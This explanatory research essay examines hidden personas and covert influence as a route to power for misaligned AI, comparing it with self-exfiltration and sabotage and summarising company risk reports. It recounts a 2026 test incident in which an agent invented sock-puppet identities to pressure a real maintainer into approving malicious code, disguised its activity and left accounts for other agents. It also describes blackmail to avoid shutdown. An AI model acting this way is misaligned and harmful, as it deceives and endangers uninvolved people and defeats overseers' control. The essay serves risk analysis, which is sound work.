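# Covert social influence as a route to power for a misaligned AI system

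## What counts as an AI seeking power through hidden personas?

Covert social influence is one of several ways an AI system might gain power that nobody meant it to have. Without human direction, the system invents people and organisations, runs them online as if they were real and independent, and uses the trust they earn to change what a government or company does. The idea combines two subjects that researchers have mostly studied separately, AI systems that pursue the wrong ends and propaganda that hides its source. Researchers who study such propaganda usually assume that a person is behind the false names.

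In an invented example, an electricity trading firm uses an AI system to make its trades. The national energy regulator proposes that a person must approve every large automated trade, and the firm doesn't object. Without being asked to respond, the AI system opens accounts posing as a retired grid engineer, a small consumers' group and an energy newsletter. For months the engineer answers technical questions in public forums. Then the group quotes him against the proposal, and the newsletter reports on the group. A freelance lawyer who knows the group only by email files the group's objections and meets the regulator's staff. The regulator withdraws the proposal. The AI system continues to make large trades without human approval and keeps all three identities for future use.

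### The basic terms

An agent is an AI model that takes many steps on its own with tools such as a browser, email or code. The trading system is an agent, unlike a chatbot that answers one question about electricity prices. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent makes plans, handles uncertain outcomes and works "with little to no human oversight".

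A system is misaligned when it pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend, as when the trading system fights a rule that its firm accepts. Incompetence does not count. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) describes a system that tries to make money on the stock market and fails because it misjudges a price. Its designers did not intend the loss, but the system had the right objective. Misaligned behaviour looks competent, and he compares it to an employee stealing from the company rather than one giving a bad presentation. Carlsmith applies the term only to behaviour that stems from a fault in the system's objectives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment more broadly, to include any tendency to use capabilities against human intentions, values or norms. The broader definition suits hidden personas better,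 because an agent can invent a person as a means to an ordinary end.

Power-seeking means gaining resources, access or influence because they help with many different goals. Carlsmith's example is an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, wrongly sends power to only one of two towns. This is misaligned and harmful, but the system is seeking power only if it also, for example, hacks into extra computers to improve its calculations or resists being removed from the grid. None of this requires human-like desire. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, describes a supply-chain system that arranges backup suppliers and keeps its own computing resources because both help it do its job. Saying that a system "pursues" an end likewise describes the outcome its behaviour consistently tends towards. Using hidden personas combines three acts on Carlsmith's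 list of power-seeking behaviours: impersonating humans, causing humans to do things for the system, and manipulating public debate and politics.

A persona, such as the retired engineer, is a false identity maintained over time that presents itself as a real person or organisation. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes human propagandists who used ChatGPT in a campaign with fabricated American and Chinese-immigrant personas, meant to encourage an influencer critical of the United States. A persona network is several personas, such as the engineer, the consumers' group and the newsletter, that support one another and seem independent but share a hidden controller. A persona acts as a sock puppet when it endorses or defends another in its network, as the newsletter would if it praised the engineer. A human intermediary, such as the lawyer, is a real person who knowingly or unknowingly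 acts for a persona in the physical, legal or financial world.

A covert influence operation is an organised attempt to change beliefs or decisions while hiding who is behind it. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of accounts from Russia that were promoting a self-described "expert community" based in Israel, which OpenAI banned in August 2026. OpenAI's definition covers public opinion and political outcomes, but for an AI system the term must also cover commercial decisions, since a bank or a cloud provider may control things as useful as anything a ministry controls.

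Such an operation can deceive people even if everything it posts is true. Every technical answer the engineer gave might be correct, but his readers would still be deceived because they think they are hearing from an engineer. *Puppets or partners?* (2026), a paper on campaigns in which real people post AI-written messages from their own accounts, takes a similar view, that the main moral objection may be to deceit about where the influence comes from more than to machine authorship.

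Leverage is the ability to change what a government, company or other institution does. A newsletter with 50,000 readers has leverage over a regulator only if the regulator acts differently because of it.

### Four cases, by operator

The operator of a campaign is whoever sets its aim and decides how it is run. AI can be involved in a campaign at very different points, and treating these as the same causes much confusion.

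| Case | Who sets the aim | Who runs the personas | Who decides to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assisted campaign | People | People, with AI-written text | People |
| 2. Delegated campaign | People | Agents | People |
| 3. Improvised deception | People, who set a task but no campaign | An agent | The agent |
| 4. Self-directed campaign | The AI system | The AI system | The AI system |

OpenAI exposed several AI-assisted campaigns in 2026. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), it described two clusters of accounts, probably from China, that it had banned. Much of the help such operators want is clerical. The users in the June threat report asked ChatGPT to write code to automate logins, extract usernames, format worksheets and polish their work reports. Since they wrote work reports, they presumably had a boss, which suggests that humans were still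 in charge.

In a delegated campaign, people choose the aim and AI agents do the daily work. The advanced form is usually called a malicious AI swarm. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memory, coordinate toward shared objectives while varying tone and content, adapt in real time to engagement and human responses, operate with minimal human oversight, and can deploy across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts relied on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts, and detectors caught them because supposedly separate accounts behaved too much alike.

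In a later paper on the risk in Africa, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) turn this into something researchers could test for. They name five dimensions, each a matter of degree: multiplicity (several agents or personas), coordination around a shared objective, persistence of identity or role, adaptation to feedback, and collective agency, meaning that the system divides up tasks and revises tactics with less continuous human direction. They no longer require reach across platforms. They exclude floods of AI-written posts, sets of accounts that repost central messages on a fixed schedule, and human teams that manage their accounts with AI help. They found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale, and they expect mixed human and AI operations to come first.

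The Africa paper also has a ladder of four levels: AI-assisted content production, coordinated synthetic personas, adaptive multi-agent campaigning, and goal-revising swarms. These don't match the four cases in the table one for one, because the ladder is ordered by how much of the work the software does, while the table classifies campaigns by whose ends they serve. A goal-revising swarm changes its intermediate objectives and sustains its own campaign, but its final aim can still be that of a ministry or a political party, in which case the campaign is delegated. Even a single agent with one carefully kept persona would be running a self-directed campaign if the aim were its own.

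In improvised deception, an agent given an ordinary task invents personas because they look like a way to finish it. This has happened outside the laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 AISI test in which an agent created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer to approve malicious code.

The threat model concerns the self-directed campaign, in which an AI system builds personas to pursue lasting goals of its own. "Of its own" means only that no developer or user gave it those goals, and "lasting" means that they extend beyond any single task. The closest behavior anyone has observed is improvised deception, in which an AI system uses false identities without being told to deceive. In those cases, however, the goal comes from the people who set the task, and the personas have no use once the task is over.

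*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a catalogue of behaviours to test models for, includes a category for a model that builds trust with decision-makers and manipulates them to loosen safety constraints or widen its own autonomy. Such a model might quietly discredit safety objections when talking to executives while appearing compliant to safety engineers. Its goals are the same as in a self-directed campaign, but it uses no hidden persona, since everyone involved knows they are dealing with the model.

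### Neighbouring threats

Open persuasion by a chatbot does not count, because the user knows that a machine is talking, even though a single conversation may change the user's vote. Evidence on how persuasive such conversations are is still relevant, because a hidden persona would use the same skill.

A model that gains influence through users' attachment isn't using a hidden persona either, as long as it doesn't pretend to be anyone else. Some people grow fond of AI companions, which developers design to simulate personal relationships, and those users might well campaign to keep a model running. However, a model that courted an official under a human name would be using a hidden persona.

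Cases where people use AI to seize power are harder to distinguish from an AI seeking power for itself. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how one person or a small group could use very advanced AI to take over a state. One mechanism it describes is the secret loyalty, in which someone builds an AI system that seems to serve the law or the public but covertly advances that person's interests. A secretly loyal system might run exactly the same persona network as a self-directed one, so an investigator who found the network could tell little about which kind of system was running it without tracing the aim back to its origin. A case can also shift from one category to the other over time. Forethought notes that plotters might unwittingly rely on misaligned systems, succeed for a while, and then lose power to those systems.

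### Two hard cases

Suppose a company tells a marketing agent to "grow our audience", and the agent creates a network of forty fan personas who praise the products and answer one another's posts. Whether the agent is misaligned depends on what the company intended, which the instruction alone doesn't show. If the managers would be appalled, the means were unintended and this is improvised deception. If they hoped for something of the kind and preferred not to ask, it is closer to a delegated campaign. Carlsmith faces the same problem with designers who think that unwanted power-seeking is likely and deploy the system anyway. He counts the result as unintended, but concedes that this choice isn't particularly principled.

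The forty fans are also a resource, but using them isn't power-seeking in a sense that should cause much alarm, as long as the agent uses them only to grow the audience. There is more reason for concern if it keeps them after the job ends, conceals them from its own managers, or uses them for a purpose nobody gave it, such as a customer protest against the company's plan to replace it. Any one of these would be evidence that the agent has a goal of its own, though an agent that only conceals the fans could also be trying to protect the assigned task. Carlsmith admits to having no rigorous way of telling whether behaviour comes from a system's objectives or from some other fault, and an outside observer of the forty fans would have none either.

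In the second case, an AI system writes to legislators under its own name, unasked, to argue against a law that would restrict it. This could be misaligned and power-seeking, but it falls outside this route because it is not covert. The legislators can discount the argument as they would any interested party's. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues likewise treat AI tools with clear disclosure and no impersonation as potentially good for civic life. The case would count if the same system secretly paid a real research institute to publish its arguments. Even without a false name, the institute would be a human intermediary that hides the source.

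### Five stages

A self-directed campaign would have to manage five stages to get from a first false account to lasting power. The stages need not come in strict order, since a system that started with money could buy some of the trust it would otherwise have to earn. In judging whether a system could manage them, it helps to distinguish capability, what a model can do when it tries, from propensity, what it tends to do unasked. A system might be able to manage every stage and never begin. It also helps to distinguish a single success from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a comparable set of past cases.

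1. Obtain accounts and a place to run. Personas need email addresses, phone numbers and profiles that survive a platform's checks, and the system behind them needs computing power that its developers don't notice or can't withdraw. The trading system in the example borrowed its firm's servers.
2. Build trust. A persona needs a history, a consistent character and people who vouch for it, some of whom may be other personas.
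3. Gain money or human intermediaries. Software cannot attend a meeting in person or sign a contract as a legal adult. The lawyer did what the consumers' group could not.
4. Influence a decision. The regulator has to act differently from how it would have acted anyway, which is a much higher bar than readership and far harder to verify.
5. Keep the gain. Regulators can reopen a question, and platforms can delete a network overnight. Even a gain that lasts may be small: Carlsmith sets his mark for high-impact power-seeking at more than $1 trillion of damage in total, and one withdrawn rule on electricity trading is nowhere near it. To matter on that scale, a system would have to turn each gain into the means for the next before anyone traced the personas back to it.

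## Why might a misaligned AI choose covert influence over other routes to power?

An AI system seeking power could steal money, tamper with its developer's research, or simply work on the people who talk to it every day. Building a network of false identities looks slow and laborious beside any of these. The argument that a misaligned system might do it anyway has four premises:

1. Resources and influence help with many different goals, so many systems would have a reason to seek them.
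2. A system whose goals conflict with those of its overseers has a reason to hide them.
3. A system without a body needs people to act for it.
4. False identities can get people to act without revealing who is asking.

All four arguments are about what would be useful to a system with certain goals. They don't establish whether any real system has such goals, and each is open to an objection that limits its scope.

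### The four premises

The best-known version of the first premise comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that systems with very different final goals would tend to share certain intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. For example, a system built to prove theorems could prove more with more computers, and it couldn't prove any if someone switched it off. Carlsmith's 2021 report applies similar reasoning to systems that make plans and understand how power would help them carry out those plans.

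Covert influence can be useful for gaining power, but an AI system may have no motive to seek it. An agent that wants to finish a spreadsheet by noon gains nothing from befriending a legislator who could help it next year, and Carlsmith accepts that short planning horizons weaken the incentive to seek power. Developers can also check whether training creates this incentive. According to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for training environments that rewarded the model for pursuing goals far beyond the immediate task, or in which gaining resources or influence would help it score well. It found none that rated highly on these criteria.

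That result is reassuring but isn't conclusive, because models carry habits from training into situations that training never covered. Anthropic notes that rewarding long-term planning could in theory produce power-seeking even if every rewarded outcome was harmless. Customers also want agents that can handle longer projects, which gives developers a commercial reason to train models to plan further ahead. The premise holds mainly for systems with long-term goals.

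Bostrom also gave the classic account of concealment. In his takeover scenario, a "covert preparation" phase comes before any open move. The system behaves cooperatively while it gathers strength, because overseers who learned its real goals would retrain it or shut it down. It stops pretending only when they can no longer stop it.

Concealment on this scale has to work every time, and a system would presumably get caught deceiving people before it became good at it. Anthropic makes a similar argument about a model that avoids all risk of getting caught by doing nothing suspicious, or by acting only in ways that would go unnoticed for many months after release. The company thinks such a strategy is very unlikely to have developed in models up to the level of Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview, without earlier failures revealing it.

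The objection weakens as models improve. Anthropic gives less weight to its experience with past models in judging Mythos Preview, because capability increased more than it had between previous releases. Early failures also serve as a warning only if somebody notices them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a later report by the company, cites an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a retrospective review, which it began after similar trouble at OpenAI.

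To support the third premise, Bostrom retells a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI since the early 2000s. An AI system emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, then uses payment, blackmail or deception to get one person it finds online to mix the vials that arrive. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI systems wouldn't need to be smarter than people to defeat them. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level system would have enough computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The copies could recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises, and the allies could rent servers and buy property for them. Because the property would legally belong to people, the authorities might see nothing unusual.

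An AI system often needs people for their legal standing, even as it needs them less and less for labor. It can write software, trade and rent servers online, and robots may eventually do the rest of the work. But better robots would not remove a bank's requirement to identify its account holders, or the rule that only members can vote in a parliament.

The fourth premise, which leads specifically to personas, has the least support in the early literature. Bostrom lists social manipulation among six "superpowers" that an advanced system might have, and he mentions winning human support and persuading states to adopt a policy. A system could do both under its own name, and it could also make threats that way. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4 used no persona when it blackmailed a supervisor to avoid being shut down. Personas also have disadvantages,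 because a suspicious reader can check a false biography, and a system that people already trust can't draw on that trust when it poses as a stranger.

False identities are worth the effort when people would refuse or report a request if they knew who was making it. An official weighing a rule on AI would discount an AI system's opinion of it. A cloud company's employee would report an unknown AI system that wanted a server without logs, but might help a small research firm with an ordinary-looking order. Several personas can also fake independent agreement, which a single persona cannot do, however persuasive it is. The case for covert influence as a route to power therefore depends on how often a power-seeking system would need to make requests of this kind.

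### Influence without a disguise

*What Failure Looks Like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, suggests that a misaligned AI might rarely need a false identity to gain influence. It describes how training might favour systems that seek influence, because such systems would do well on whatever their developers measured. They would hide their motives but gain influence by being good at their jobs, earning money for their owners and giving policy advice sensible enough that people asked for more. The danger comes later, when some shock makes many automated systems fail at once and people find that they cannot take back control.

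*Persuasion Tools* (2020), a post by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, considers programs that tailor propaganda, select what people read or persuade them in conversation. Political and ideological groups could use these tools until society reasoned too badly to deal with the risks of AI, without any person or AI having planned that outcome. The scenario doesn't involve a scheming AI, but it suggests an obstacle for one. If AI-run persuasion becomes powerful enough to win real leverage, people will probably use it first. A misaligned system would then have to compete with professional propagandists for an audience that had already learned to distrust strangers online.

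### Two scenarios from 2025

Kokotajlo later led the writing of *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional month-by-month forecast about a company called OpenBrain. One of its models, Agent-4, is misaligned and designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. In the darker of the two endings, Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the company and then to the US government, which gives it more and more to run. The AI systems kill humanity only after they control an economy of robots. Influence over people is decisive in this story, but Agent-5 exercises most of it under its own name and with official approval.

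The AI Futures Project has published a variant of its *AI 2027* scenario in which OpenBrain's chief executive secretly makes the models loyal to himself. Agent-5 writes his speeches, gives his rivals subtly worse advice at important moments, and promotes favourable stories about him through the social media algorithms that it runs or helps to write. It does all of this covertly, without needing to invent a person. Because a human directs the plot, this is a case of secret loyalty rather than of an AI seeking power for itself.

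*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes a story about a model called Sable that secretly copies itself out of the company that made it. Sable therefore has no official position, and nobody seeks its advice. It has to find its own money, computers and laboratory workers, and most of the people it deals with don't know they are working for an AI system. False identities matter far more in this story than in *AI 2027*, but Sable uses them mainly to obtain supplies and labour, and the decisive step is an engineered disease.

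Both accounts are fiction and assume systems well beyond today's, so they can't show how likely either course is. They do suggest that the choice would depend on whether the system holds a trusted position, where it can influence people openly, or has escaped and has to pretend to be a person.

### The alternatives compared

The scores below are rough judgements about a system somewhat more capable than current ones. For a system far beyond human ability, every route might be quick.

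| Route | Speed | Visibility | Need for human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden personas | Slow: months or years to earn trust | Low at first, rising with each contact | High |
| Theft of money or computing power | Fast: hours to weeks | High once the owner checks | Low for the theft, higher for using the proceeds |
| Sabotage inside the developer | Mixed: quick to carry out, slow to pay off | Medium to high, because staff and software monitor the work | Low |
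| Open influence through conversations | Immediate reach, slow effect | The speaker is visible, but a slight slant is hard to see | Low: the users come by themselves |

Theft gets results soonest. The most ambitious form is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights, the numbers that define it, to an outside server. Anthropic judged in its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 that starting such an escape would take only a few actions, but that these would be highly suspicious. The escaped copy would then have to pay for its own computing, and a lack of funds or a technical error might shut it down. Anthropic also thought that an escaped Opus 4.6 would have relatively little chance of causing a catastrophe, though Mowshowitz doubts that this still applies to the company's newer models. Stolen money and computing power don't by themselves change what any institution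 does, but an AI could use them to run a persona network that might.

Sabotage appeals for a different reason, because the developer builds the next model. A hidden flaw in safety research or training data could affect every later system, and lobbying through a fake consumers' group would not give the AI access to a model's weights. But the AI would have to work in the most closely watched place it could choose. Anthropic expects code review to catch some attempts, and notes that the chips for running models are so valuable that many employees might investigate unexplained use.

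The strongest alternative to hidden personas is open influence through a chatbot's ordinary conversations. More than a billion people use AI, and copies of one model share the same tendencies without communicating. If the model leaned slightly towards one view of AI regulation, it would put that view to more people in a day than a persona network could reach in years, though how much these conversations would change beliefs is a separate question. A chatbot can't choose who consults it, however, so personas are better suited to a plan that depends on a few particular people. A chatbot's slant is also easier to measure, because researchers can ask it the same question a thousand times but can't rerun a six-month friendship between a persona and a ministry adviser.

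Persona networks risk exposure repeatedly to achieve this precision. If each action has an independent one in a thousand chance of revealing the network, the probability of staying hidden through *n* actions is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 37% after 1,000 actions and less than 1% after 5,000. Real risks are less regular, since a careful network might avoid the most dangerous contacts and one exposed account can expose the others. Even so, a persona network has to avoid detection for as long as it operates, whereas a thief may need to do so only for an afternoon.

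A system that already had the trust of its developer or a government would have little reason to prefer false identities. False identities make more sense for a system without that trust, or for one that needs a specific favour that no one would knowingly do for an AI.

### The pathways in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published the most detailed company account of how its own models might seek power or otherwise cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system, Model 2. It names eight specific pathways from misalignment to disaster. Six concern Anthropic's own research and systems:

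- deliberately weak work across safety research
- targeted interference with safety research
- hidden flaws in code that would help later misaligned models
- corrupted training data for later models
- self-exfiltration
- a lasting unauthorised copy inside the company

The remaining two are interference with research at other AI developers and "undermining decisions within major governments".

The listed pathways include influence on outside institutions, but in a form quite unlike a persona network. In Anthropic's scenario, described in the February report, officials use a Claude model in their work, and the model shapes the information that reaches decision-makers to widen its own freedom of action or serve some other interest. The officials know they are using an AI system but don't know it is steering them. No pathway covers false identities, or a campaign aimed at a bank, a cloud provider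 or the public, although an escaped model could presumably turn to any of these.

The August report rates the overall risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. The February rating was very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from use outside the company, including government work, unlikely compared with harm from internal use, and thinks its safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent it. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the reasoning is that outside organisations use the models less heavily and more conservatively.

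In February Anthropic had set out its view of the government pathway in more detail. A model would have to act often, across many exchanges with officials and their advisers, and the task would be moderately complex. The company counted three things against success:

| Obstacle to influencing a government from within | Anthropic's rating in February 2026 | Would it also hinder a persona network? |
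|---|---|---|
| The model has no consistent goals that would lead it to try | Strong | Yes, since a network needs even more consistency |
| Governments are slow to rely on AI | Moderate | No, since a persona can write to an office that uses no AI |
| Someone would notice odd reasoning or advice | Weak | Partly, if the model runs where its developer can monitor it |

The last column goes beyond Anthropic's analysis, and its middle row matters most. A ministry that bans AI models from its offices is still exposed to an AI that poses as an engineer and sends it a well-informed letter. Anthropic's reassurance about governments therefore applies to hidden personas only to the extent that its models lack lasting goals.

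Anthropic's risk reports have included or omitted this pathway depending on how widely the model was released. The *2025 pilot risk report* included it. The April 2026 update on Mythos Preview left it out, along with all other pathways that depended on outside use, because only a small group of customers had access.

Anthropic doesn't claim that its list is complete, but in February it argued that the named pathways, together with others that share their risk factors and safeguards, cover "the vast majority of relevant risk". Mowshowitz disputes how the August report uses the list. He thinks that showing eight foreseen dangers are under control provides little evidence about an unforeseen one, because Anthropic has thought specifically about how to stop those eight. The persona route is a fair test of this disagreement because, like the listed pathways, it requires lasting goals and secrecy,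 but much of the activity would take place on platforms and in inboxes that Anthropic doesn't control.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also reviewed the August assessment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. If the risk is low because capabilities are limited, the rating will soon be out of date as models improve.

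### The timing objection

A persona may need a year or more to earn an official's confidence, and few models stay at the frontier that long. Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's leading model in February 2026. By early April the company had the much more capable Mythos Preview, and by mid-July it had Mythos 5 and Model 2. A model that began cultivating a ministry adviser in February would no longer have been the company's best by April, while the relationship was still new. Developers often keep older models available for a while, but customers move their work to newer ones, and the older model loses the accounts and tools that came with that work.

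A short campaign can work even if neither the system nor its goal persists for long. Public consultations often last only weeks, and a system might buy established accounts instead of building them up. But a short campaign would usually influence only a single decision. The lasting power that makes this threat model alarming requires either a copy of the system to persist or its goal to survive in other systems.

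A copy of the AI could persist outside the developer after self-exfiltration, or as an unauthorised process on the developer's own machines. In February, Anthropic thought that an escaped copy of Opus 4.6 would be near or beyond the limit of its abilities in trying to support itself while avoiding detection. A copy hiding on the developer's machines would have to evade current safeguards and any added later. Both judgements concern a model that Anthropic has since surpassed, so they are better evidence of what makes these routes difficult than of how difficult they are now.

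*AI 2027* describes a misaligned model that passes its goal to the next model. A model could attempt this by corrupting its successor's training data. Anthropic's February report suggests this would be hard, because the model would need to plant far more data than it could produce in one session, keep each example inconspicuous, and hope that the result survived later inspections. The AI Futures Project mentions a subtler possibility from recent experiments, in which one model passed some of its preferences to another through data that had no apparent connection to them. But both models had to come from the same base model, and a preference is much simpler than a plan to influence a government.

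A later model might also develop the same hidden goal without the earlier one passing it on. Anthropic trains successive models in similar ways, and it treats the good behaviour of earlier models as some evidence about later ones. Similar training would also reproduce a fault that nobody had noticed. The new model could then take over the old one's personas if it found the passwords and notes before any employee did. This would take less skill than corrupting training data but much more luck.

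People can also keep a campaign going. A consumers' group invented by an AI system may attract real members and donations, and it can continue after its fictional founder stops responding. By then, the group will probably follow its members' wishes, which may have little to do with what the AI system wanted.

The timing objection is therefore serious for long campaigns by current models, but much less so for theft, which can succeed within a model's working life. It also shows that the case for personas is partly circular. A system that could keep a copy of itself running undetected for two years would already have much of the money, computing power and secrecy that the false identities were supposed to provide. It would still lack standing with the institutions that could shut it down, which neither stolen money nor stolen computers can directly supply.

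## Has any AI system built false identities on its own initiative?

At least one has. The agent that pressured a software maintainer during the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test invented people, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to the institute, it invented them only to complete the task it had been set.

### The July 2026 incident

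AISI was measuring how well AI models attack computer networks. Each agent received a capture-the-flag challenge, in which it had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. To compare a new simulated network with an existing one, AISI tested seven models across both in 122 runs, including 43 with Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had open internet access, as a human attacker would, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. AISI didn't tell the agents to leave the live internet alone or to avoid manipulating people, because its earlier experience gave no clear reason to think that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

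In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. Most of the 19 came from one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five.

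AISI mistakenly told some agents that a network was off limits when the intended solution required it, which made their task almost impossible. Mythos 5 received these faulty instructions in 10 runs and tried to attack the forbidden network in seven of them, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a news account of the two organisations' findings. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. But the faulty instructions can't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the agent acted this way even when it had the instructions it needed for a legitimate solution.

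In the worst run, the agent first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then concluded that the target network used software from GitHub, the website where programmers share and review code, and searched there for projects that might be connected. It chose one belonging to a developer who had no part in the test. The agent was attempting a supply-chain attack, which means corrupting software that the real target will later install.

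Anyone can propose a change to a public GitHub project, but a maintainer has to approve it, so the agent now needed a person's cooperation. It researched the project's maintainers, opened an account while disguising where its internet traffic came from, proposed its change and emailed the maintainer to urge approval. It also created other identities to add pressure. AISI's technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, describes one of these, a sock puppet account that posed as another person and endorsed the code. The two accounts formed a very small persona network. Human attackers had earlier put similar pressure on the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool.

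An outside developer examined the code and warned publicly that it was malicious. The agent responded with emails and comments meant to make the change look safe. It called the problem an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it, and then tried to add the malicious code again. It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting over under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to real people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run what it sent.

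The maintainer never approved the change. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. According to XenoSpectrum, the agent kept trying until it used up its text allowance. AISI learned of the episode on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and ended all the runs within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but judged that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being vigilant.

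Some of the accounts remained after the runs that created them had ended. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge, and explained how to reuse what it had left behind. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that a Mythos 5 agent deliberately published its own login details so that others could use them. Later agents found the accounts and used them. A long campaign by short-lived models would depend on this kind of handover. But every agent here had the same assignment, so the episode doesn't show that an agent would preserve an identity for a purpose of its own.

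The misconduct was more varied in the other eight Mythos 5 runs that Anthropic examined. In six, the model repeatedly tried to guess the password of the computer running the evaluation. Elsewhere it published a fake payment page and tried to log in to a real developer's GitHub account. Much of this is deceptive, but the model appears to have made sustained use of invented people only in the remaining run.

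### Did the agent know that its targets were real?

The evidence is mixed on whether the agent believed the developers were real people. At one point in its written reasoning, it described GitHub as "genuinely real", but it went on to treat the developers as characters in the exercise and even called them "personas". If it sincerely believed they were characters, its conduct would look more like a serious mistake about where the exercise ended than a willingness to deceive strangers.

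In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their earlier work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. They either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with the outside world simulated, or asked it directly about the maintainer. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of added information, from none to all 16 pieces.

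With about four additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behaviour didn't change. With all 16, it continued the attack in every sample, counting preparation for a further attack as continuing. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

That last figure is alarming, but a plain prohibition still stopped the attack in 22 of 25 samples, after 16 facts about the maintainer had stopped none. The model seems to have responded to instructions far more than to evidence that it would hurt someone. Developers normally put such prohibitions in the original instructions, where they might work better than in a summary.

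Other models also showed the gap between answers and actions seen in Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often kept attacking in circumstances where, if asked, they said this would harm real people. For some of the six, the gap shrank or disappeared when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real instead of whether the attack would cause harm. Depending on the model, they reasoned explicitly about harm in 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, often while also claiming that the people or systems were simulated.

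Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 argued that a project containing a file for an AI coding assistant must belong to a bot, although many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as proof that its environment was artificial. None of the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

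The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", because the errors all favoured the conclusion that let the task continue. Mythos 5 made them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Anthropic found similarly biased reasoning in its September study of other Claude incidents. In those cases, however, the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and a misconfiguration had made this untrue.

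In its first assessment of Mythos 5, before the incident, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that the model was aware at the time that it was transgressing. This evidence comes from different tests, but it makes an innocent misunderstanding less plausible. That explanation remains possible because Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and its answers, and nobody can check either against an independent record of what the model believed.

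### How common is it?

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges and tested eight models on them, again with the cyber classifiers off. Each run began with a summary of failed attempts, because similar failures had preceded the real attack. Another AI model simulated the outside world, so nothing the models did reached a real person.

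The researchers divided the attack into five stages, from investigating an outside project to trying to deliver malicious code to it. Creating a fake identity was the first stage with effects beyond the exercise. Claude Opus 4.8 reached it in 27% of its runs but went on to influence a human reviewer in only 6%, perhaps because it often ran out of working memory first. The two rates were closer together in the other models, which suggests that those models usually went on to use the fake identities they created. However, the threshold for a fake identity may have been low, so a throwaway account in a made-up name may have counted even though it is much less elaborate than a persona maintained for a year.

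| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
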